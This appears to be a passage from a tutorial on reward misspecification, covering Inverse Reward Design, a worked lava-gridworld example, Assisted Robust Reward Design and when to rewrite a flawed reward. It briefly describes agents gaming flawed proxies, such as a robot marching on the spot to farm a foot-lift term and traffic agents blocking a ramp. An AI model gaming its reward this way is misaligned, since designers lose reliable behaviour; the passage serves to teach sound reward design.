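A reward can work well in every training environment and still fail in a new one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour they truly value *in the training environment*.

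Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of dirt a robot crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w$ the weights the designer would want if they had thought of everything. Let $\phi(w')$ be the average feature counts of a robot that trains on weights $w'$. The assumption then becomes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(w')\big)}, \qquad P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w).$$

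The first formula gives the chance that a designer who wants $w$ would write $\tilde w$. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The second formula uses Bayes' rule and a prior $P(w)$ to infer the likely true weights from the written ones.

The standard illustration is a robot that has to reach some gold. The designer trains it on maps with grass and dirt but no lava, so the written reward doesn't mention lava. On those maps, the count of lava squares is 0 for every possible policy, so the lava weight is multiplied by 0 and drops out of both formulas. The written reward gives the robot a lot of information about grass and dirt but leaves its belief about lava unchanged. A conventional robot would treat lava as harmless because the reward has no term for it.

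Now lava appears on a new map. In this invented version, the gold is worth 10 points and each square of dirt subtracts 0.1. The short route crosses two squares of dirt and three of lava, and the long one crosses ten of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to three lava weights.

| True weight of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.2 | 9 |
| 0 | 9.8 | 9 |
| +5 | 24.8 | 9 |
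| Average | 9.8 | 9 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward will still cross the lava if it maximises the average reward, because that route still scores higher on average. To avoid the lava, it also has to plan cautiously, for example by choosing the route with the better worst case, which is the long one. This caution will also make it avoid harmless things it hasn't seen before, such as a carpet.

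Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in training, so it doesn't help with the marching robot, which already behaves badly there. Even experts often write rewards that don't meet this assumption, as the one-hour sessions run by Booth and colleagues showed. The method suits a reward that has passed its tests and will be used in conditions the tests didn't include.

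### Looking for the situations where a reward misleads

The designer could also find problems like the lava before the robot encounters them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) starts from the same uncertainty about the true reward but uses it during development. Its method searches for environments where the current reward may well lead to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who revises the reward. He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified driving task.

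In the lava example, a good map for the next test would have a strip of lava across the short route, because the three candidate weights would lead to different routes. When the designer sees the robot walk into the lava, they know which term is missing. A map with only grass and dirt would be a poor choice, because all three weights lead to the same route there.

The search can propose only environments that the generating program can produce, so it will miss any hazard the program leaves out, such as lava or a child running into the road. Each proposal also takes some of the designer's time, so this approach makes most sense when a failure after release would be serious.

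### When to stop patching and rewrite

Pan and colleagues' categories of flawed proxies are a fair guide to whether a patch is enough. If the reward measures the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, the engineer can change the weights. If it measures the wrong quantity, a patch usually replaces one problem with another. In the traffic example, a penalty for stopping on the ramp would teach the cars to creep along it. Replacing average speed with commute time removes the reason to block the ramp.

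The foot-lift term has the same fault. The designer wanted the robot to pick up its feet while walking, but the program counts how often it does so. A better term would be the average height of the feet as they swing, awarded once at the end of the attempt. An average doesn't grow with time, so marching on the spot would earn nothing extra.

Other signs also favour a rewrite:

- A repair fixes one pair of saved rollouts and reverses another, and this happens again with the next repair.
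- The failure depends on something that no term measures, such as grip force.
- Nobody on the team can say what a term is for, or what would go wrong without it.
- The task has changed since someone wrote the reward.

The fault may lie in the rule that ends an attempt, the limits on the robot's joints or a test that anyone can edit. A new reward would leave all of these in place, so it helps to rule them out before writing one.

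A rewrite of the reward should start from the specification sheet, because starting from the old code tends to bring back the old assumptions. Each failure in the saved rollouts can become a test, with a note of which behaviour should score higher, and the new reward has to pass all of these tests before anyone trains with it.
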